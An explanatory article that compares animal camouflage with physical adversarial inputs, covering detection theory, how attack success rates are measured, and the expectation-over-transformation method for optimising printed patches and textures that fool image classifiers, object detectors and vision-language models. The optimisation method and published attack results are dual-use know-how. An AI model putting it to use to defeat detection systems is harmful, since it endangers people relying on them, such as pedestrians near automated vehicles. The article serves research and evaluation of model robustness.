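# Camouflage Science and Adversarial Inputs That Survive Changing Views and Different Models

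## What camouflage and adversarial inputs are, and how each is tested

Camouflage is colouring, patterning, shape or behaviour that lowers the chance of an observer detecting or recognising an animal or object. An adversarial input is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The alteration can be a faint change to every pixel of a digital picture, or a printed pattern that a person wears on a shirt or sticks to the roof of a car. The printed pattern resembles camouflage. In both cases, the pattern stays the same while the distance, lighting, background and observer change in ways that neither evolution nor the attacker controls.

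### The kinds of camouflage

Most of the vocabulary comes from Abbott Thayer, an American painter who published on animal colouring from 1896, and Hugh Cott, a British zoologist who was an army camouflage instructor in the Second World War. Cott's *Adaptive Coloration in Animals* (1940) consolidated the work of Thayer and others. The book lacked experimental evidence that the mechanisms worked, as Cuthill (2019) points out in *Camouflage*, but it was so thorough that the subject looked finished. Biologists have supplied most of the missing evidence since about 2000.

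In background matching, a target resembles the colours and textures behind it. The match only has to hold for the observer's eyes. A moth does not need to reflect the same spectrum as bark, as long as both stimulate a bird's few types of colour receptor in the same way.

Disruptive coloration uses high-contrast markings to create false edges and break up the body's outline or surface. In Cott's definition, the real form gives way to "an apparent but unreal configuration".

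Countershading is darker colouring on the side that receives more light. It cancels the body's shading, which would otherwise reveal a solid, rounded object. *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* (Huang and Caro, 2023) still defines it in Thayer's words: animals are "darkest on those parts which tend to be most lighted". The entomologist Edward Poulton had proposed the same idea a few years before Thayer.

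In masquerade, an animal resembles a particular uninteresting object, such as a twig or a bird dropping. A predator may see the animal clearly and still ignore it.

Motion dazzle consists of bold stripes or zigzags that are supposed to make a moving target's speed and direction hard to judge. Allied navies painted ships this way in the First World War, but there is no good evidence that it reduced losses. Merilaita, Scott-Samuel and Cuthill (2017), in *How camouflage works*, describe the modern experiments as mixed and sometimes contradictory. *Motion dazzle and camouflage as distinct anti-predator defenses* found that an appearance that protected moving prey could make the same prey easier to find at rest. Cuthill does not count dazzle as camouflage in the strict sense, since an observer who misjudges a target's speed has already found it.

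### Adversarial inputs and the models they act on

The standard definition is a small optimisation problem. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The attacker looks for an altered image *x′* that solves

maximise *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) subject to ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget of 16/255 in its benchmark, so no colour value of any pixel may change by more than 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Printed patches are limited by area instead, because the attacker can use any colour that the printer can reproduce inside the patch. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo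 and Yuan, 2026) tested square patches on images of people, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the box around the person.

The attacker's method depends on access to the model. With full ("white-box") access, the attacker can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the loss, then change the pixels to increase it. Without full access, the attacker can query the model and use its answers, or build the input on a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the target. An attack can be much less successful on a model other than the one it was built on. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a basic iterative attack fooled the network it was made on 99.6 per cent of the time, but fooled a model with a different architecture only 7.5 per cent of the time.

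A classifier gives the whole image one label, while an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the model's evidence supports that label. The operator sets a threshold, often 0.5, and the software discards every box that scores below it. In detection theory, this kind of threshold is called the criterion. Testers also check whether a box is in the right place by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. This ratio is called intersection over union, and the usual pass mark is 0.5.

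### Testing camouflage

The best-known method for testing camouflage uses artificial prey and wild birds. In *Disruptive coloration and background pattern matching* (2005), Innes Cuthill and colleagues gave moth-like targets different wing patterns and a dead mealworm for a body, left them where birds could find them, and recorded how long each one lasted.

A recent study in Western Australia illustrates the method. McLellan, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Camouflage Using Surface Disruption*, compared six designs of triangular target, each with half a live mealworm sticking out below it. They pinned the targets in random order to trees at least 3 metres apart, in blocks of 60 with ten of each design. The blocks were at least 500 metres apart so that birds would not learn to associate the experimenters with food. In the first of two experiments, the researchers checked the targets after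 3, 6 and 21 hours. If the mealworm was gone, they recorded a kill by a bird. If it was still there at the last check, or if ants or spiders had got to it, they treated the target as "censored", meaning that it had escaped birds up to that time, but its full survival time was unknown. The statistical model also has to allow for place and season, which explained most of the variation in survival here.

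The result is a survival curve for each design, showing the share of targets still uneaten at each check. Researchers compare two designs by their hazards, the rates at which predators take the remaining targets. The hazard ratio is the first design's hazard divided by the second's, and a value below 1 means the first design survives better. The usual analysis, the Cox model, assumes that this ratio stays constant through the trial. If it does, the first design's surviving share equals the second's raised to the power of the hazard ratio.

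*Camouflage in lichen moths* describes an experiment that set out 100 moth models on bark and 100 on lichen for 72 hours. Predators attacked 52 on bark and 35 on lichen, so 48 and 65 per cent survived. From the final counts alone, the hazard ratio for lichen against bark is ln(0.65) / ln(0.48), or about 0.59. Dividing 35 by 52 gives 0.67, which understates the advantage of lichen because the models on bark run out faster, leaving fewer for predators to attack.

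The ratio depends on the reference design. *What's in a band?*, a field test of the Banded Swallowtail butterfly's wing pattern, used the natural pattern as its reference and found relative risks of 1.68 for a distorted band, 1.86 for a grey one and 2.86 for a band both grey and distorted. If the grey, distorted band were the reference instead, the natural pattern's relative risk would be 0.35.

Birds are the right observers for testing a moth's camouflage, but they leave little record of what they saw. People searching for targets on a screen or in the field can also provide response times, errors and eye movements. In *Camouflaging moving objects* (2017), for example, Hall, Baddeley and colleagues asked people to pick out the odd shape from a group of moving objects, with and without patterns that matched the background. These tests are limited because people in a search experiment know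 what to look for and soon learn that an unusual colour gives the target away, while a foraging bird has other prey to find and other things to do. A bird's eyes also differ from ours, and questions about why a pattern evolved depend on what the predator sees.

### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the model makes the error the attacker intended, so it depends heavily on which trials are counted. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. This is sensible because the attack did not cause errors that the model was already making.

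Covering part of the target can also affect the result, so Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared each optimised decal on a simulated vehicle roof with an ordinary design of the same size. Against a model asked to outline "a parked car", one optimised decal succeeded 42.1 per cent of the time and the ordinary design 37.0 per cent. Optimisation therefore added about 5 percentage points, while nearly nine tenths of the optimised decal's success rate came from putting any decal on the roof.

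Liang and colleagues argue that subtraction of this kind can understate an attack, because the attack cannot spoil images that the control has already spoiled. They put a plain grey patch on each image first, keep only the images in which the model still detects the person, and then count how many of those the adversarial patch spoils. For the parked-car figures, that method would give about 8 per cent (5.1 points divided by the 63 per cent of vehicles that remained), assuming that every vehicle lost under the ordinary design is also lost under the optimised one. Both numbers are valid, but they measure the effect over different sets of vehicles.

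The confidence threshold matters at least as much, because a success rate means little without it. If a patch lowers a detector's score for a pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.65, the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.7 but fails at 0.6. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) warns that high success rates at a strict threshold often fall sharply when the threshold is lowered slightly, and instead plots success across the full range of thresholds.

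Physical trials also tend to be small. Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on die-cast model vehicles, photographed them and recorded no successes. They reported an upper bound of 13.3 per cent on the success rate, which is consistent with the 12.1 per cent they had found in simulation.

### Four outcomes

A mealworm on a test target may go uneaten because no bird came near, because one did but noticed nothing, or because a bird looked straight at the target and either saw no food or mistook it for a piece of bark. An attack's success rate can also combine different outcomes. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of physical attacks on pedestrian detectors, counts a wrong category, a low confidence score and a badly placed box all as the same failure. Both kinds of test therefore need separate names for four outcomes.

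| Outcome | Camouflage that aims at it | Attack on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Not detected | Background matching, countershading, disruptive coloration | Suppressing the score until the detector returns no box |
| Detected but not located | Motion dazzle, which corrupts judgements of speed and direction | Moving the box off the target |
| Located but not recognised | Disruptive coloration, where it breaks up a familiar shape | Lowering confidence in every label while the region still stands out |
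| Taken for something else | Masquerade | Changing the label |

Disruptive coloration appears twice because it can act at two stages. False edges may stop an observer from noticing the animal, or the observer may notice some bright patches but fail to put them together into an animal. Huang and Caro place disruptive coloration under avoiding detection in their table of definitions but under avoiding identification in their text.

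One experiment on masquerade separates the outcomes well. Cuthill reports that John Skelhorn and colleagues used domestic chicks that had no experience of twigs.

Researchers let each chick explore an arena that was empty, contained hawthorn branches, or contained hawthorn branches bound in purple thread. They then offered the birds caterpillars that look like hawthorn twigs. Chicks that had seen ordinary branches took longer to attack the caterpillars and handled them more cautiously. Chicks that had seen only purple branches behaved much like those that had seen none. All the birds had the same chance of seeing the caterpillars, so the groups differed in what they took the caterpillars for.

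Detection and recognition are not always separate. Cuthill notes that a bird that has learnt to treat twigs as background may never attend to a twig-like caterpillar, which would be a failure of detection rather than recognition. In frogs, some neurons respond directly to small, dark, moving spots, so finding prey and recognising it are a single process.

A classifier must always give some label, so every successful attack on it belongs in the last row of the table. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if it must produce a particular one. Detectors can fail in more ways, and *Out-of-the-box* (2025) reports separate success rates for removing a detection, changing its label and adding a false detection. The third row is hard to observe in an ordinary detector because the software discards any box without a confident label, which looks the same from outside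 as no detection.

Liang and colleagues call a failure omission when the model gives no box, substitution when the box lands on the patch, and displacement when it lands on neither the patch nor the person. They applied all their patches digitally, always with the aim of suppressing the detection. The result depended largely on the form of the model's output. Qwen3-VL-2B, which writes box coordinates as ordinary text, never omitted the box. Its failure rate was 20.1 per cent at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5 and 95.6 per cent at 0.9, entirely because of misplaced boxes.

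The kind of failure can also change with the scene. Another model, InternVL3-2B, failed on 57.7 per cent of test images similar to those used to make the patch, and nearly all of those failures were omissions. On street scenes filmed from a moving vehicle, the same patch caused failures 35.4 per cent of the time, mostly displacements. The patch was trained to cause omissions, and these fell from 56.7 to 4.6 per cent, so it had almost stopped working as intended even though the overall failure rate fell much less.

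A moth that leaves its usual tree or meets a different species of bird faces the same kind of change as an adversarial input that is seen from a new view or given to a different model. Both cases raise the question of which properties let a fixed pattern keep working when the conditions and the observer change.

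## What detection theory says about hidden targets and repeated looks

A bird may pass over a moth because it had too little evidence that anything was there, or because it had some evidence but needed more before it would stop and look. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Psychologists apply it to people searching X-rays, and biologists apply it to foraging birds. It also fits a program that scores boxes in a photograph, so it provides a common scale for camouflage and adversarial inputs.

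### Sensitivity and criterion

Detection theory reduces each look to a single number, the amount of evidence for a target. This number varies even between looks at the same scene, because the scene and the observer's nervous system both add noise. Looks at an empty background produce one distribution of values, and looks at a background with a target produce another with a higher average. The harder the target is to see, the more the two distributions overlap. The observer sets a criterion and reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds it. *Beyond detection rate* sets out the standard terms for the outcomes. Reporting a target that is present is a hit, failing to report it is a miss, and reporting a target that is absent is a false alarm.

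Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, two observed rates are enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The same two rates give the position of the criterion, for which *Mistaking imagination for reality* uses the usual formula:

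c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

When c is zero, the criterion lies halfway between the two averages and favours neither answer. A positive c means the observer needs more evidence before reporting a target.

If an observer finds 84 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 16 per cent of empty scenes, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2, and c is 0. The table compares this observer with two others who find fewer targets.

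| Case | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Better-hidden target | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| More cautious observer | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |

Halving d′ and raising the criterion both cut the hit rate to 69 per cent. Only the false alarms show which of them happened.

In field trials with artificial moths, nobody counts how often birds peck at bare bark, so survival data cannot give d′. Comparisons between designs are more reliable than absolute survival rates because the same birds meet all the designs. If the birds become generally more cautious, survival rises for every design.

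An animal's criterion can change while its sensitivity stays the same. Alves-Pinto, Sollini and Sumner (2012), in *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics*, tested ferrets on detecting a tone in noise, using two procedures that presented different ranges of loudness within a session. The ferrets were equally sensitive under both, but their decisions depended on which sounds the session contained. Their criterion also changed from trial to trial, and they were more likely to report a tone after correctly reporting that there was none than after correctly detecting one.

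### Camouflage as a lower signal-to-noise ratio

In d′, the gap between the averages is the signal and the spread around them is the noise. Merilaita and colleagues use the signal-to-noise ratio more loosely to explain the different kinds of camouflage together. They follow visual processing from spots and lines through edges and surfaces to whole objects, and identify the signal and the noise at each stage.

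Background matching weakens the signal. Disruptive coloration weakens the true edges and adds false ones. Masquerade leaves the signal as strong as ever but adds a false one that points to a twig or a stone. Some fish combine a dark stripe through the real eye with a false eyespot elsewhere on the body. Merilaita and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial prey in which fish aimed their attacks at an intact eye-like mark and away from one with a stripe through it.

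Vision is open to this kind of interference because it discards most of the information it receives. By their figures, the human retina processes about a billion bits per second, the optic nerve carries about 1 per cent of that, and detailed analysis at the focus of attention handles only about 100 bits per second. An observer working from so little information has to rely on shortcuts, which a pattern can exploit.

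The background also adds noise. In predation experiments that kept the prey's resemblance to the background constant, predators found fewer prey when the background had more varied or more complex shapes. The value of d′ therefore depends on the combination of pattern, background and observer.

"Noise" here includes both random variation and misleading structure. Random variation, such as moving leaves or irregular firing in nerve cells, differs from look to look and widens the two distributions. Misleading structure, such as a false edge, is there every time the observer looks and moves the target's average towards the background's. More looks therefore help against random variation but do little against misleading structure.

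### Foraging birds and rare targets

The best place for the criterion depends on how common targets are and what each mistake costs. If targets appear in a share *p* of scenes, an observer who wants the lowest average cost should report one only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from background, where

β = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

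For normal distributions of equal width, the best criterion is c = ln(β) / d′. If an observer has a d′ of 2, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best c is 0 when half the scenes contain a target, and the observer finds 84 per cent of the targets. When one scene in ten contains a target, c rises to 1.1 and the observer finds only 46 per cent. When one in a hundred does, the observer finds about 10 per cent, although the targets are equally well hidden in all three cases.

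*Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey* (Getty and Krebs, 1985) applied this reasoning to great tits. Its model predicted that a bird would attack cryptic prey with a probability between 0 and 1 that depended on the prey's relative frequency, instead of always taking one type and always ignoring another. When the researchers changed the frequencies unpredictably, the birds adjusted in the predicted direction but late. Their behaviour suited the average conditions over several hours, including part of the previous day. A cryptic prey type that suddenly becomes common should therefore keep some of the protection of being rare until the birds adjust.

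Experience can also change sensitivity. Hamalainen and Thorogood found that great tits that had sampled prey with warning colours became better at telling new prey of that kind from cryptic prey, though the benefit did not grow steadily with experience.

Biologists have criticised the simple formula for the criterion because it treats each encounter separately. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (2017) used mathematical models to show that when present danger also affects future decisions, an increase in predators can make prey less responsive to an ambiguous cue, the opposite of what the standard theory predicts. Holen and Sherratt (2021), in *Coping with Danger and Deception*, responded to this kind of criticism by reviewing less familiar detection models that allow for repeated encounters. The dispute is over where an animal should set its criterion and does not challenge the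 division into sensitivity and criterion.

People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that when they cut the share of displays containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later demonstrations with letters, driving hazards, luggage and mammograms. The effect can be much larger when targets are extremely rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

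Most of this effect comes from a stricter criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between a low share of targets (1 to 30 per cent) and a medium one (40 to 60 per cent). It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The criterion was stricter at low prevalence by 1.80 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by 0.13, with an interval that included zero.

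The shift of 1.80 is probably too high for many real searches. Small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which may reflect selective publication. The shift was also larger when researchers told people after every trial whether they were right, and few baggage screeners or radiologists get feedback that quickly.

Attempts to correct the effect also suggest that it comes from a shift in the criterion. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to respond more slowly. Detection of rare targets improved only with short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people received feedback. These bursts also raised false alarms, as a looser criterion would.

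A camouflaged animal or soldier therefore benefits from being rare as well as hard to see. An experiment in which half the displays contain a target leaves out the benefit of rarity, so it may rank camouflage patterns correctly and still overstate how often a sentry would detect any of them when targets are rare.

### Success rates at one threshold

In an object detector, the confidence score serves as the evidence, so the success rate of a patch that hides people is a miss rate at the threshold the operator sets. Suppose the scores for background average 0 and those for people average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A patch lowers every person's score by 0.5, which reduces d′ from 2 to 1.5. This same reduction hides 4.5 per cent of the people the detector would otherwise have found when the threshold is 0, 18 per cent when it is 1, and 38 per cent when it is 2.

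Real detectors show differences just as large. Liang and colleagues tested a patch against GDINO-Tiny, a detector that finds objects from a text description, and it succeeded 4.5 per cent of the time at a threshold of 0.1, 63.6 per cent at the usual 0.3, and 81.2 per cent at 0.4. The patch had pushed most people's scores into the range between 0.1 and 0.4, so the detector would still have found them at a low enough threshold. Against YOLO11s, a smaller detector with a fixed list of object types, the patch's success fell only from 83.8 per cent at a threshold of 0.7 to 67.2 per cent at 0.1, because most people's scores had dropped below 0.1. The two attacks have fairly similar success rates at the usual settings, 63.6 and 78.3 per cent, but lowering the threshold would defeat only the attack on GDINO-Tiny.

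One response is to average over thresholds. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) averaged the success rate over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and found 0.77 for a patterned T-shirt and 0.89 for a dress, compared with 0.09 for clothes with a random pattern. An average is harder to inflate by choosing a convenient threshold, but a mean of 0.5 could come from a patch that works half the time at every threshold or from one that always works above 0.5 and never below it. A curve of success against threshold, like the one in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, would distinguish the two cases.

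That curve still leaves out false alarms. Lowering the threshold finds more hidden people, but it also puts more boxes around lamp posts and shadows. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of background. If target and background scores are normally distributed with equal width, the area is 0.92 when d′ is 2 and 0.76 when d′ is 1. Detector scores may not be normally distributed, but the area means the same thing either way.

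Researchers who study object detectors more often use average precision. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, recall is the share of real objects it finds, and average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. *ARMOR* (2026), which describes a defence for detectors that look for cars in aerial images, reports both average precision and the average confidence for real cars. If an attack lowered every score by the same amount, average confidence would drop but average precision would stay the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Such an attack would only shift the criterion, and the operator could undo it by moving the threshold.

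Average precision can fall almost to zero even when the detector has missed nobody completely. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which a patch had broken one good box into several partial ones, or shrunk it to cover only the upper body. The scoring rules count each of these boxes as a false alarm and the person as a miss, although a car would still brake. Cao and colleagues therefore count a pedestrian as hidden only if no box touches them at all. This rule is strict for each person, but an attack succeeds on an image if it hides just one pedestrian, so crowded scenes give it more chances.

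### The value of repeated looks

All these measures score one image at a time, but a bird can look again, and a car's camera records many frames of the same pedestrian. The calculation below, which is not a published result, applies the standard rule for the variance of an average to *n* looks at one target.

It assumes that every look has the same d′, that the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that the noise in any two looks has the same correlation *r*, between 0 and 1. The observer averages the evidence from all the looks and then makes one decision.

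The noise in each look can be split into a part common to all the looks, with variance *r*, and a part peculiar to that look, with variance 1 − *r*. Averaging divides the second part by *n* and leaves the first unchanged, so the noise in the average has variance *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. The target still raises the average evidence by d′. Dividing by the new standard deviation gives the sensitivity after *n* looks:

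d′ₙ = d′ / √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*) = d′ × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

For a well-hidden target with a d′ of 0.5, a single look with a neutral criterion gives 60 per cent hits and 40 per cent false alarms, which is not much better than guessing. The table shows what 25 looks would add.

| Correlation between looks | d′ after 25 looks | Hits, neutral criterion | d′ with unlimited looks |
|---|---|---|---|
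| 0 | 2.50 | 89% | No limit |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 75% | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 64% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.50 |

Twenty-five looks make a nearly invisible target easy to detect if the noise in each look is independent. But when the noise in different looks has a correlation of 0.5, 25 looks provide less information than two independent ones, and more looks cannot raise d′ above 0.71.

Equal correlation between looks is the least realistic assumption. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, while views from opposite sides of a target may have little in common, so an observer gains more by moving than by staring. The result also depends on averaging the looks. An observer who instead reported a target whenever any single look passed the criterion would find more targets, but a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent per look would grow to 99 per cent over 25 independent looks.

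When people search simple displays, their misses on repeated looks seem to be only weakly correlated. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) describes searches for a letter T among Ls, in which people miss 5 to 10 per cent of clearly visible targets. Missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing it again in the same display. If the errors are fully independent, someone who misses 7 per cent of targets on one look would miss about 0.5 per cent on both looks. A camouflaged target is harder, because the resemblance that caused the first miss is still there on the second look.

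A pattern that lowers the evidence in every view is like common noise, except that its effect is always in the same direction. Twenty-five independent looks at the target, each with a d′ of 0.5, give a combined d′ of 2.5. An attack that removes 3 units of evidence from one frame fools the detector in that frame, but it lowers the average by only 0.12 and leaves the combined d′ at 1.9. A pattern that removes just 0.4 units from every frame lowers the combined d′ to 0.5. The weaker effect does more damage because averaging does not reduce it. Expectation over transformation searches for patterns of this kind by optimising an adversarial input for its average effect over changes in view and lighting.

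*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tests whether a printed patch has such a constant effect by building a three-dimensional model of a real scene from photographs, attaching a fixed patch to an object in it, and rendering the result from new positions. The paper calls the set of viewing conditions in which the attack succeeds the attack's operational envelope. Across 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, patches that worked from the view they were made for often failed outside a narrow range of positions.

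In seven real scenes, the method's success rates were 99.3 per cent consistent with those from photographs of printed patches. The common shortcut of warping a flat patch and pasting it into a picture was 93.5 per cent consistent overall, but in close views from a steep angle it could predict a high success rate when the printed patch almost never worked.

The shape of the envelope matters as well as its size. Suppose a patch hides a pedestrian in half of all views. If those views were scattered at random, the patch would have about a one in a thousand chance of working in ten frames in a row. If they formed one continuous range of angles and distances, a car approaching through that range might miss the pedestrian in all ten frames.

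## Expectation over transformation, from printed turtles to whole vehicles

The first adversarial images worked only over a narrow range of views. An attacker calculated a change to the pixels of one digital image, and the attack relied on the model receiving almost exactly those pixels. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues showed that some of these images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed, but their camera faced the page almost straight on. Around the same time, other researchers found that a small change in framing or distance often undid the attack.

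Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, cropped adversarial images to a region containing the object before giving them to the network. This restored accuracy almost to the level for unaltered images. They found that when a network recognises an object, it responds almost linearly to small changes in that part of the image, so its score is roughly the sum of a term from the object and a term from the perturbation. Cropping hardly changed the object term, because the networks had learned to recognise objects at many sizes and positions, but it shrank the perturbation term, because the perturbation's effect depended on its size and position. An attacker who allowed for one crop gained little, because the defender could use a different one.

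Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested how distance affects attacks on stop-sign detection. They made adversarial versions of 100 photographs of signs, printed them on A4 paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres on the road for signs that small. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 65 per cent of the unaltered signs and 29 per cent of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28 and 27 per cent, so the attack had almost no effect. However, the second comparison includes fewer than 30 detected signs, because the detector missed most of the unaltered ones at that distance.

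One pattern, however, worked better against the detector from further away. It was one of a coarser set made to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier. At 0.5 metres the detector found 70 per cent as many altered signs as unaltered ones, and at 1.5 metres only 23 per cent as many. A camera has a fixed number of pixels, so fine detail disappears as the sign gets smaller in the picture, while coarse blotches remain visible.

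Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make an input that stayed adversarial in most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact". By December of the same year, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) had partly answered the question themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. Their patterns fooled two detectors across image sequences and also worked as physical objects, but needed large perturbations.

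### The objective and how an attacker solves it

Expectation over transformation provided a general method. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, started from the standard targeted attack, which raises the probability that the model gives one picture a label of the attacker's choice. They replaced the single picture with a whole distribution of altered versions of it. The attacker looks for the input *x′* that solves

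maximise E[log *P*(*k* | *t*(*x′*))] − λ E[‖LAB(*t*(*x′*)) − LAB(*t*(*x*))‖]

Here *x* is the original, *k* is the label the attacker wants, and *t* is one transformation, such as a rotation by ten degrees in dimmer light. E is the average over transformations drawn at random from a distribution the attacker chooses. The first term is the average log-probability of *k*. The second penalises visible differences between the altered input and the original, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

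The logarithm gives extra weight to views in which the attack is failing. A view in which the model gives the target label a probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.1 to the average, while a view with a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6. The attacker therefore gains more by improving a bad view than a good one, but the objective is still an average, so an attack can score well even if it always fails in a few views.

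The penalty compares the two versions after the transformation because that is how an observer would see them. This matters most for solid objects, where *x* is the texture that covers the surface and *t*(*x*) is a picture of the object. A bright mark on the underside of a model turtle adds nothing to the penalty when the picture shows the turtle from above.

The algorithm cannot calculate the average over every possible view, so it uses samples to estimate that average. At each step it draws a few transformations at random, applies each one to the current pattern, and runs the model on the results. For each view it calculates the gradient, which lists how much the objective would change if each colour value in the pattern changed slightly. It then moves the pattern a short way in the direction of the average gradient and brings any out-of-range colours back into the valid range. Each small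 sample gives a noisy estimate of the true gradient, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

The algorithm keeps one pattern throughout, tests it in every view it samples, and averages the resulting gradients. An attacker who instead made a separate pattern for each view and blended them would probably get a blur that worked in none of the views.

To calculate the gradient, the attacker has to trace how a change in the texture changes the picture. For a fixed pose and simple lighting, Athalye and colleagues write the rendering as

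*t*(*x*) = *Mx* + *b*

Each row of the matrix *M* lists how much each point of the texture contributes to one pixel of the picture, and *b* supplies the background. If *g* is the gradient for the pixels, then *M*ᵀ*g* is the gradient for the texture. Multiplying by *M*ᵀ sends each pixel's gradient back to the points on the surface that contributed to that pixel. Points on the far side of the object get zero gradient from that view. The software calculates a new *M* and *b* for each pose.

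The distribution of transformations can include anything the attacker can simulate. The researchers added random colour errors because their 3D printer's colours varied from one print to the next, and they also added camera noise and changes in lighting. An attacker can likewise include the random cropping that a defence applies to images. Athalye and colleagues concluded that defences based on random transformations are not secure, because the attacker can average over them.

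### The turtle, the baseball and their simulated relatives

All the 2018 tests attacked Inception V3, an image classifier that labels 78 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly. For flat images, the researchers altered 1,000 photographs, each to make the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label, and tested each altered photograph under 1,000 random combinations of size, rotation, position, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label 96.4 per cent of the time and the correct one 0.9 per cent. It labelled the unaltered photographs correctly 70 per cent of the time under the same transformations.

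Solid objects were harder than flat images. The researchers made textures for ten simulated objects, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, using 20 random target labels for each object. Over 100 random poses per texture, the average success rate was 83.4 per cent. The standard deviation was 21.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the flat images, because most textures worked very well but some worked badly.

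They then printed two of the objects in colour and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it some other wrong label in 16, and recognised it as a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31, and recognised it in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. As untargeted attacks, for which any wrong label counts, the turtle succeeded in 98 per cent of photographs and the baseball in 90 per cent. The baseball's 59 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way even if the photographs were independent, which pictures from a single walk are not.

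Many of the other wrong labels were related to the target. After "rifle", the turtle's most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball sometimes became "coffee" or "bakery". In those views the pattern had moved the model's output towards the target, but a related label scored slightly higher than the target itself.

### Why a wider range of conditions needs a larger change

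Athalye and colleagues noted that a wider distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Making an image robust to rotation alone takes a smaller change than making it robust to rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Solid objects usually need larger changes than flat images. By the researchers' measure, the average colour difference per pixel was about 100 times as large for the simulated objects as for the photographs, though the two experiments also used different penalties. At the extreme, no pattern can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

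A simple linear model, which is not a published result, shows why a pattern needs a larger budget to work in more than one view. The budget is the length of the step that changes the pattern. Suppose that in each view the evidence for the target label rises in proportion to how far the pattern moves along that view's gradient. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the gradients for two views, each scaled to length 1, with an angle θ between them.

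The best step for improving the attack equally in both views is along the average of the two gradients. If each gradient has length 1 and the angle between them is θ, their sum has length 2 cos(θ/2), and its dot product with either gradient is 1 + cos θ, which equals 2 cos²(θ/2). Dividing the dot product by the length shows that a step of length 1 gains cos(θ/2) in each view. To gain as much in both views as an ordinary attack gains in one, the attacker needs a step 1 / cos(θ/2) times as long.

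| Angle between gradients | Gain in each view | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 150° | 0.26 | 3.86 |
| 180° | 0 | No budget is enough |

Adding a second view barely increases the required perturbation budget when both views need similar changes. The budget doubles when the two views' gradients are 120 degrees apart. If the gradients point in opposite directions, any change that helps in one view does equal harm in the other.

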